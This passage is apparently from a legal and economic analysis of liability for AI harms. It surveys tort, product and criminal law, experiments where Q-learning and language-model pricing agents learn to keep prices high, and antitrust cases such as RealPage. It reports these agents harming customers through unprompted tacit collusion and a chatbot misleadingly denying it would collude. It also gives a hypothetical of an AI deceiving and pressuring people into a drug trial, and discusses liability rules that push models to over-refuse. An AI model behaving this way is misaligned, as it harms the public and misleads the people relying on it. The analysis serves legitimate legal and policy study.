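The traders in the other example may have no claim in negligence even in version C, where the firm was plainly careless. American negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The traders lost only money, whereas the cold store's neighbours suffered injuries and damage to their buildings.

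Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem". He suggests that developers should owe a duty to take care not to release programs whose acts would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This duty would be easy to apply to most harms. For spoofing, however, a court would still need some behavioural test of intent, because it would have to decide whether a person who behaved like the program would have intended to cancel the orders.

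He also proposes a *malfunction doctrine*. If a model behaves much as a criminal would, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find the developer careless on that evidence alone. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects negligence to be the main route to liability where no contract settles the matter. Whether a defendant owes a duty of care depends on the facts of each case, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the taskforce's legal statement on AI harms. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026).

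Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, describes how the duty of care varies along the supply chain. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model could owe a duty for creating a "source of danger" if it knew what harm misuse could do and released the model without suitable safeguards. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could cause far more widespread damage.

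California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not create liability, so a victim still has to prove her claim, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In version D, the firm could not blame the program, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. The statute may have little practical effect. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

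### Vicarious liability

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault. If programs counted as employees, the trading firm might have to pay even in version D. English law does not allow this. Stevens & Bolton report the Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. A company is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly, so here too it has a reason to replace employees with programs. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law should not let people lower their duty of care in this way.

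An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, so extending vicarious liability to programs would require courts to decide whether a program was negligent. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, is told that it is, and is poisoned. If the model made up the answer, one could compare it to a professional who invents facts. But if it found the answer in an unreliable database that its developer had supplied, the model might have behaved reasonably given its information. The developer would then escape vicarious liability despite having chosen the database carelessly. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should examine the developer's conduct directly.

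A court could do both, but he thinks this would distort safety decisions. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests because this makes the model itself look careful, even though checking users' identities would prevent more harm.

English law can reach a similar result in some relationships through a *non-delegable duty*, which a defendant cannot discharge by giving the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce therefore thinks a hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a supplier's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the supplier. The trading firm has no comparable relationship with strangers who trade on the same exchange.

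### Product liability

The maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness. U.S. courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial court held that a chatbot was one.

The liability is less strict than it sounds. In design-defect cases, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to the calculation about the audit. Others ask what level of safety consumers would expect, which can be more demanding. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax". If a developer programs a safety measure with a goal such as "do not crash", every crash departs from what the developer intended and could count as a malfunction, however good the design. He objects that this would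 penalise measures meant to reduce harm.

As Ramakrishnan emphasises, product liability also requires someone to have sold or distributed the product. The trading firm built its program for its own use, so the firm would fall outside these rules. An AI company would too if its unreleased model caused harm during internal use.

British law is narrower still. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers death, injury and damage to private property, and A&O Shearman report that the Act generally applies to AI only as part of a physical product, such as a car. The Law Commission announced in July 2025 that it would review how the law treats software.

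The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

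The Directive would not help the traders. Only human beings can claim, and only for losses that result from death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for business use, or destroyed personal data. It also gives manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That resembles version D. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances, but where it applies, even a regime known for strict liability can leave the victim of an undiscoverable defect without compensation.

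A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

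### Weil, Ramakrishnan and dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American courts impose strict liability for such *abnormally dangerous activities*. Broadly, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks building powerful systems that nobody fully understands fits this description.

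Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts consider too few of the defendant's choices. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether her trip was important enough to justify the risk or whether she needed such a large car. Similarly, Weil expects courts to examine whether a developer carried out the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the system at all. This is the same activity-level problem as in the cold store example. Weil adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that reasonable care requires only established safety practices. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would also have a reason to invent better ones.

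Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous system can itself be careless. Courts have accepted, for example, that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who released a model despite a serious risk and then argued that nobody could have prevented the harm. This is a good answer when the remaining risk is clearly too high. It works less well in close cases, since a court would have to find out that the cold store's program saved only $70,000 to know that it was a bad idea. If the program saved $150,000, using it would be reasonable, but the neighbours would still bear the remaining harm.

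Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm their models cause but receive only a small part of the benefit. He has in mind *foundation models*, large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. Suppose a developer is deciding how readily its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse too often. Weil would have governments subsidise the benefits separately and let developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to refuse a particular question.

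He seems right about that, but the argument is much weaker for a program with one commercial purpose. Nearly all the benefit of the spoofing program goes to the firm that runs it, so making the firm pay for the harm would discourage little that other people value.

They also disagree about catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5bn in assets and a 2% risk of causing $200bn of harm, which it can reduce by choosing one of three safety regimes. The developer can lose at most $5bn, so its expected cost is the price of the regime plus $5bn multiplied by the remaining risk. The last column assumes that a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care.

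| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $200m |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, as Ramakrishnan points out, the advanced regime is cheapest for the developer because it removes the threat of liability. The comprehensive regime would be better for society, since it costs $150m more than the advanced one and prevents another $800m of expected harm. But if a court required the comprehensive regime, the advanced one would no longer protect the developer from liability, and the basic regime would again be cheapest at $60m. Negligence therefore leads to better precautions here only if the court requires less than the expected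 harm would justify.

Weil would address this problem with punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives and pressures people into joining a drug trial, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, an expected harm of $2bn. Divided among the participants, that would give each an extra $20m.

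The arithmetic works only if every deployment this risky leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the extra award would have to be $20bn to have the same effect. Weil accepts that his method depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. He also acknowledges that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and resist awards that are many times the actual loss, as this one would be. Compulsory insurance, which he also favours, would make a developer pay for the risk before anything went wrong.

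In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a model bill along Weil's lines, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill is a template and has no force unless a legislature enacts it. It would declare the development of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1bn of property damage. Like AB 316, it would exclude the defence that the system acted autonomously, but it would also remove the need to prove fault, which AB 316 does not. Smaller harms would stay under the existing rules.

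Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, think that no single rule suits every kind of AI harm, and the arguments above support that view. The case for strict liability is strongest when serious danger remains after careful work and the benefits go mostly to the company that creates the danger. When a general-purpose model helps many people who pay its developer little or nothing, the case for negligence is strongest.

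### Crimes without a guilty mind

Legislatures sometimes create strict-liability crimes too. Most are *public-welfare offences*, such as the food and drug offences in *Park*, and concern dangers to the public.

Courts are reluctant to extend strict criminal liability. In *Morissette v United States* (1952), a man openly collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing that the government had abandoned them, and sold them for $84. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that Congress had not removed the traditional requirement of intent from theft by failing to mention it. In *Staples v United States* (1994), police found a rifle that had been modified to fire automatically but was not registered as a machine gun. Its owner said he did not know it could fire that way. The Court required proof that he knew, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in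 prison. English courts also presume that a crime requires a guilty mind.

If a statute made it a crime to create a false impression of demand and did not mention intent, courts would therefore probably require some knowledge, especially if the penalty included prison. But a legislature could state clearly that no guilty mind was necessary. The trading firm would then be guilty in all four versions, and the prosecutor would have to prove only what the program did.

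Critics usually object that such a law condemns people who have done nothing wrong. In version D, the engineer took every reasonable precaution, and she could have avoided the crime only by not launching a program that looked harmless. If she were convicted, the public would be told that she had behaved badly when she had not. Supporters can reply that anyone who enters a dangerous business chooses to accept its risks, and that a strict rule gives firms a reason to look for dangers no one has yet described. Those arguments may justify making them pay, but they do not show that they deserve blame.

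As a compromise, the *Model Penal Code* generally reduces an offence without fault to a "violation", which is not a crime and cannot lead to prison. For the trading firm, a fine for a violation would work much like strict civil liability, except that the money would go to the state. The fine would not depend on traders suing, which is an advantage because the firm's extra $0.27m a month may come from thousands of traders who each lose too little to sue. A court order to hand over the profit would have the same advantage without treating anyone as a criminal.

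### Discrimination by advertising systems

Under the doctrine of *disparate impact* in American discrimination law, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. The defendant can justify the practice by showing a legitimate need for it, but loses if an equally effective and less harmful alternative was available.

Advertising systems can reach men and women unequally without anyone intending it, because they search for the people most likely to respond. In a 2019 experiment, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues placed several job advertisements on Facebook and specified the same target audience for each. Facebook's system showed the supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% female and the lumber jobs to one that was 90% male.

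In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements, partly on the basis of disparate impact. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid a penalty of about $115,000, and agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to begin removing the doctrine from their regulations. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Under the employment statute, plaintiffs who prove only disparate impact are largely limited to back pay and orders that change the employer's practice, while victims of intentional discrimination can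 recover compensatory and punitive damages.

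## Experiments in which pricing programs learn to keep prices high

The trading firm is invented, but economists have studied a similar problem in detail with programs that set prices. Two competing shops each tell a program to maximise profit, and customers end up paying more than they would under ordinary competition, although neither owner asked for this.

These experiments concern *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either could win customers by cutting its price, but each owner expects the other to match the cut within the hour. Both stations would then sell about as much petrol as before at a lower price, so neither owner cuts. Economists have generally thought that tacit collusion is hard for people to sustain without talking to each other, which is one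 reason competition authorities have tolerated it. The experiments test whether programs can sustain it more easily.

### Learning a price by trial and error

Many of the experiments use *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and a price. The situation, or *state*, is usually the pair of prices that the program and its rival charged in the previous round. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. The program normally picks the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random, and it does this less often as time passes. After each round it corrects the entry it has just used:

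new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a is the price the program charged, and Q(s, a) is the table entry for that combination. The round's profit is π, and s′ is the next state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the new state across every price a′ the program could charge next. The discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts, and the learning rate α sets how much weight the new result gets. Both lie between 0 and 1.

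Suppose the two petrol stations use such programs, with α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95. Each has been charging a high price and earning $100 a day. In one program's table, the entry for keeping the price is 2,000 and the entry for undercutting is 2,050, so the program undercuts and earns $120. The best entry for the new state is only 1,900, because in earlier rounds the rival answered price cuts with cuts of its own. The corrected entry for undercutting is therefore 0.85 × 2,050 + 0.15 × (120 + 0.95 × 1,900), or about 2,031, which is lower than before even though the day's profit rose. If the other entries stay the same, four results like this bring it below 2,000, and the program goes back to the high price without needing a theory of how its rival behaves.

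### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. Their products were similar but not identical, and each cost 1 to make. Each program chose from 15 prices. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. They played until neither had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 rounds.

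Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An average gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. In the main version, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

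High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues also examined what kept prices high. Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the firm that made it.

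Economists call the result collusion because of this pattern. They use the word for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it unprofitable for any firm to charge less. The programs developed such a scheme by trial and error, without being told to. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that the programs could not punish one another, the profit gain almost disappeared. The gain also fell to 0.16 when the researchers reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35. Collusion in this sense describes a strategy and implies nothing about what the firms' owners intended.

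### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is much scarcer, because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available there around 2017. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems.

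Assad and colleagues did not know which stations used such software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017. Well-run stations might adopt software early and also earn more for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted.

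Stations with no competitor in their postcode area earned no more after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted it, but rose by about 38% if both did. If the software had only forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit a slow learning process. By then, stations were also more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately.

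The study's evidence is indirect, because Assad and colleagues never saw the software and knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since they had estimated it at 28% in a 2020 draft.

### Pricing agents built on language models

A shop can now use a general-purpose language model to set its prices, without training it in the shop's market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or price wars. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

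Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and agents given it earned close to monopoly profits. Agents charged less when the instructions instead included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", although GPT-4 could already state this when asked. A further version told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory this should weaken collusion, because the punishment for undercutting comes later, but prices stayed about the same and price wars appeared more often in the agents' notes.

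To find out whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This increased the agent's price by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, and sentences about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Trying to avoid a price war therefore explains part of the high prices, but probably not all.

A repeat of the experiment in February 2026 used GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit implies a gain of about 0.43 on Calvano's measure. GPT-5.2 still kept prices high, though less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same instructions.

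Fish and colleagues mostly paired identical agents, but real competitors may use different models, instructions and data. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied these conditions, using a small open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and repeating some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers told "patient" agents to value future profit and "short-sighted" agents to maximise profit in the current round.

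| Two competing agents | Price compared with the competitive level, DeepSeek model | Price compared with the competitive level, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Both patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | not tested | −29% |

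Differences between the agents lowered prices with both models, but with GPT-5-mini most of the increase remained. With the DeepSeek model, three patient agents raised prices by 36%, while five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices within 8% of the competitive level, because the Q-learning program did not respond to the language model's attempts to hold a steady price.

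In the last row, one plain instruction removed the whole increase, but it also pushed prices below the competitive level, which costs the sellers money. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction, and that an authority may be unable to verify that they did.

Parts of the set-up other than the instructions can also affect the outcome. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra as pricing agents. In one market, all customers bought from the cheaper of two sellers. When the agents saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round, customers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. Customers kept 95% when the agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds.

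In experiments that changed one feature at a time, in a market with differing products, the information available to the agent affected prices most. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full record with a summary, roughly halved the price increase. Making the agent choose from a fixed list of prices had little effect. But hiding information does not always help, because in a mixed pair, an agent that could not see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that a high price was profitable. The results for mixed pairs come from single runs, so they show what can happen but don't measure how often it does.

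### Slow learning and poor learning

The Q-learning programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle at a typical setting, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what a program learns with one partner may not carry over to another. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired programs that had already settled, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time the programs had first taken to settle. The objection that learning takes too long largely does not apply to language models, because they reach high prices within a few hundred rounds.

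Other critics doubt that the programs collude at all. If a program happens to underestimate the profit from undercutting and explores too rarely to correct the estimate, it will keep charging a high price even though undercutting would be more profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives this kind of explanation for Q-learning firms, which never learn how profitable undercutting is. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

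In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, both programs had found a best response to the other in about half of the sessions, and on average the programs gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned, so poor learning does not explain everything observed. But the result depends on the learning method. Bichler and colleagues ran seven other standard methods against each other and against themselves for ten million rounds, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price.

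Customers pay the same whether programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts or by mistake, but the difference could matter if a court judged intent by a program's behaviour. A program that answers every price cut with one of its own, and so keeps its rival from undercutting, behaves as if high prices were its aim, whereas one that has never discovered the benefit of undercutting does not. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) accordingly treats collusion as a narrower category than anticompetitive pricing, limited to cases where several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices up.

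### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when no program makes threats or mistakes. Banning programs that punish price cuts, and leaving the market to remove programs that learn badly, would therefore not always prevent high prices.

In a simplified example, two websites sell the same download, which costs nothing to supply. Each day one customer, who will pay up to $10, buys it from the cheaper site. The first site uses a *no-regret* program, which in the long run earns at least about as much as any single fixed price would have. The second site charges $10 on a random half of the days and $4.80 on the rest, whatever the first site does.

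The first site's program can charge $9.99 and sell on half the days, earning about $5.00 a day on average, or charge $4.79 and sell every day, earning $4.79 a day. It learns to charge $9.99. The second site sells on its cheap days and earns $2.40 a day on average. Customers pay about $7.40 on average, although competition would normally push the price close to zero. The second site makes no threats, since its prices do not depend on its rival's. It also would not gain by undercutting $9.99 every day, because the first site's program would learn to charge less.

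Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this happens with any no-regret program, as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They prove only that prices reach a small share of the monopoly price, but their calculations suggest that the share is at least about 74%. The result depends on one seller committing to a program before the other adapts to it. If both sellers use certain common no-regret methods, prices fall to the competitive level.

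### What a firm could foresee

Published warnings that pricing programs may keep prices high date from 2020 at the latest for learning programs and from 2024 for language models. A firm that launches such a program today without any check is therefore in a position like version C of the trading firm example, in which people in the trade know of the risk and nobody checks for it.

The evidence still does not make high prices practically certain, because they depend on how many competitors there are, what software those competitors use and what information each program receives. The firm controls only some of these factors. On the German figures, a station that adopted pricing software alone should have expected no change in its margins, and its owner might not have known what the station across the road was using. These facts support a finding of negligence, or of recklessness if the owner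 knew about the research, but not of knowledge at launch.

Checking is also harder than at the trading firm, where a look at the order records would have exposed the pattern. Reading the instructions reveals little, since harmless-looking wording can raise prices. Asking the model may mislead the user. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead him to collude, is firmly told no, and relies on that answer in good faith. A simulation with several kinds of rival would be more informative, and Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole system this way, but the real rival may behave differently from all the simulated ones.

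After launch, the owner may notice that margins have risen but not know whether the program is weakening competition or forecasting demand better. Assad and colleagues could separate the two explanations only by comparing stations across the whole country, with and without competitors. A supplier whose software runs at many competing stations could make a similar comparison from its own records, so it may be better able than any of its customers to discover that the program is weakening competition.

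## Court cases and laws on pricing programs

Suppose the owners of two competing petrol stations agree to raise their prices. Two other owners never speak to each other, but their pricing programs learn to keep prices just as high. Drivers lose the same amount in both cases, but only the owners who agreed have clearly broken US or EU competition law.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust statute, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, but they treat price-fixing among competitors as unreasonable *per se*, so a plaintiff need not show that a particular agreement reduced competition. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements and *concerted practices*, in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead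 of taking the risks of competing.

### Why programs that learn alone escape

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit describes the necessary agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", so even a civil claim has a mental element. Plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices alone are not enough, because competitors may raise prices together when their costs rise or when each expects the other to follow. American courts also look for *plus factors*, such as a motive to conspire or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm unless its competitors did the same. EU law similarly leaves firms free to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do.

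In 1962, the antitrust scholar Donald Turner gave a practical reason for this leniency. A court can order firms to stop talking to each other, but it cannot sensibly order a firm to set prices as if it had no idea how its competitors would react.

The two owners across town have made no commitment to each other. Diamantis's parity test would treat their programs like employees, but that would not make the owners liable, because two managers who matched each other's prices for years without communicating would have done nothing illegal. Even an owner who bought her program hoping it would learn to avoid price wars would not, for that reason alone, have joined a price-fixing agreement.

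The answer might be different if two language-model agents sent each other messages and settled on a price. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew its terms. A court could reason that programs that can make a binding contract for their owners can also make an illegal agreement for them. In the experiments with language models, however, the agents reached high prices by watching each other's prices, without exchanging messages.

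Some competition rules cover firms that act alone, but they fit this problem badly. Section 2 of the Sherman Act and Article 102 of the EU treaty mainly cover monopolies and dominant firms. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement, but in *E.I. du Pont v FTC* (1984) an appeals court ruled that it could not condemn parallel pricing practices without some sign of unfairness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason. An owner who installed a program to forecast demand and save staff time would have such a reason.

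### The state of mind for a criminal conviction

Price-fixing can also be a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. In *United States v United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard manufacturers had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The trial judge told the jury that if these calls had affected prices, the law presumed the manufacturers had intended that effect.

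The Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. Intent is an element of a criminal antitrust offence, and the jury has to find it from the evidence. The Court was concerned that illegal conduct can be hard to distinguish from legitimate business, so convicting people without proof of intent might discourage useful competition. However, a defendant who knew that anticompetitive effects would probably follow had the required intent if they did follow. This is a lower threshold than the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge.

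Prosecutors usually have an easier task in ordinary price-fixing cases, because later courts have held that they need to prove only that the defendant knowingly joined an agreement to fix prices, not that the defendant also intended to harm competition.

An owner who had read the pricing experiments and knew that her program would probably raise prices might have the state of mind described in *Gypsum*. She would still be innocent, because the crime also requires an agreement. The European Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for infringing Article 101 intentionally or negligently. But carelessness about a program is not a concerted practice unless the firm knowingly cooperated with others.

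### People who agreed, and people who went along

Cases are easiest when people agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, an executive at an online poster seller, agreed with competitors to fix the prices of certain posters on Amazon's marketplace in 2013 and 2014. They adopted pricing programs to coordinate their price changes, and Topkins wrote code that instructed his company's software to follow the agreement. In 2015 he agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine. The program carried out the strategy he and his competitors had agreed on rather than finding an unexpected one, as in version A of the trading firm example.

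The EU's *Eturas* case involved much less human contact. Lithuanian travel agencies shared an online booking system called E-TURAS. In 2011 its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software so that an agency had to take extra steps to offer a larger discount. The agencies had not negotiated the cap with one another, and some said they had never read the message.

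The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an agency that knew about the message announcing the discount cap could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. The agency could rebut this presumption by publicly objecting to the cap, reporting it to the authorities, or providing other evidence, such as regularly giving larger discounts. But proof that the message was sent was not enough to show that an agency knew about it. A competition authority also needed other consistent evidence, which the agency had to be allowed to rebut.

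This arrangement resembles what American lawyers call a *hub-and-spoke conspiracy*. A supplier or customer is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors forms the rim. In *Interstate Circuit v United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors demanding, among other things, minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. Each letter named all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demands. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy although nobody had proved that the distributors spoke to one another. The Court considered it enough that each distributor knew the plan depended on joint action and took part.

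The difficult question about a shared pricing program is how much each user must know about the others to be liable. A firm that joins a platform knowing that all its competitors will follow a common cap has accepted a plan, but one that buys popular software because it forecasts demand well may only have chosen a good supplier.

### RealPage and rental prices

RealPage is the largest US supplier of software that helps landlords set rents for blocks of flats. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's programs used private information from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents.

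The department alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share this information, and that they had agreed with RealPage to use software designed to align their prices. According to the complaint, the people involved understood this effect and spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at user groups that RealPage organised. The allegations therefore concern what people shared and understood, as well as what the software did.

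The program calculated a range from competitors' rents and could recommend a price above that range but not below it. This would have pushed rents up even without secret data. If the range was $1,500 to $2,000 a month, the program might recommend $2,100 when demand was strong, but would not go below $1,500 when flats stood empty.

RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) restricts both the data that the software can use and its design:

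| Part of the software | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Data used to recommend a rent | Only public data and the same owner's private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Competitors' private data used for training | At least 12 months old and not from a lease still in effect |
| Geographic detail in training | No narrower than a state for three existing models, and nationwide for any others |
| Range of recommended prices | Landlords must be able to let prices fall as far below the range as they can rise above it |
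| Daily price changes | Equal percentage limits on increases and decreases, chosen by the landlord |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must set its own limits |
| Overrides | RealPage cannot discourage them or reward landlords for accepting recommendations |

If the landlord in the example let the program go 5% above the range, to $2,100, it would also need the option to let the program go 5% below, to $1,425. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years, and the Justice Department can extend this by up to 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

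A federal judge in North Carolina had approved the RealPage settlement by 18 May 2026, when MLex published *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). MLex's summary called the approval "preliminary", but WSOC-TV, a Charlotte television station, described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. The station also reported that the settlement did not cover North Carolina, whose claims were continuing. The court had entered a separate final judgment concerning the landlord Greystar in the same case on 2 March.

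RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement did not require the court to decide whether its software had broken the law. The software can still use the rents that competitors advertise, so it might learn to avoid undercutting those competitors without any private data. The settlement's restrictions on design make this harder, but they don't require the software to compete on price.

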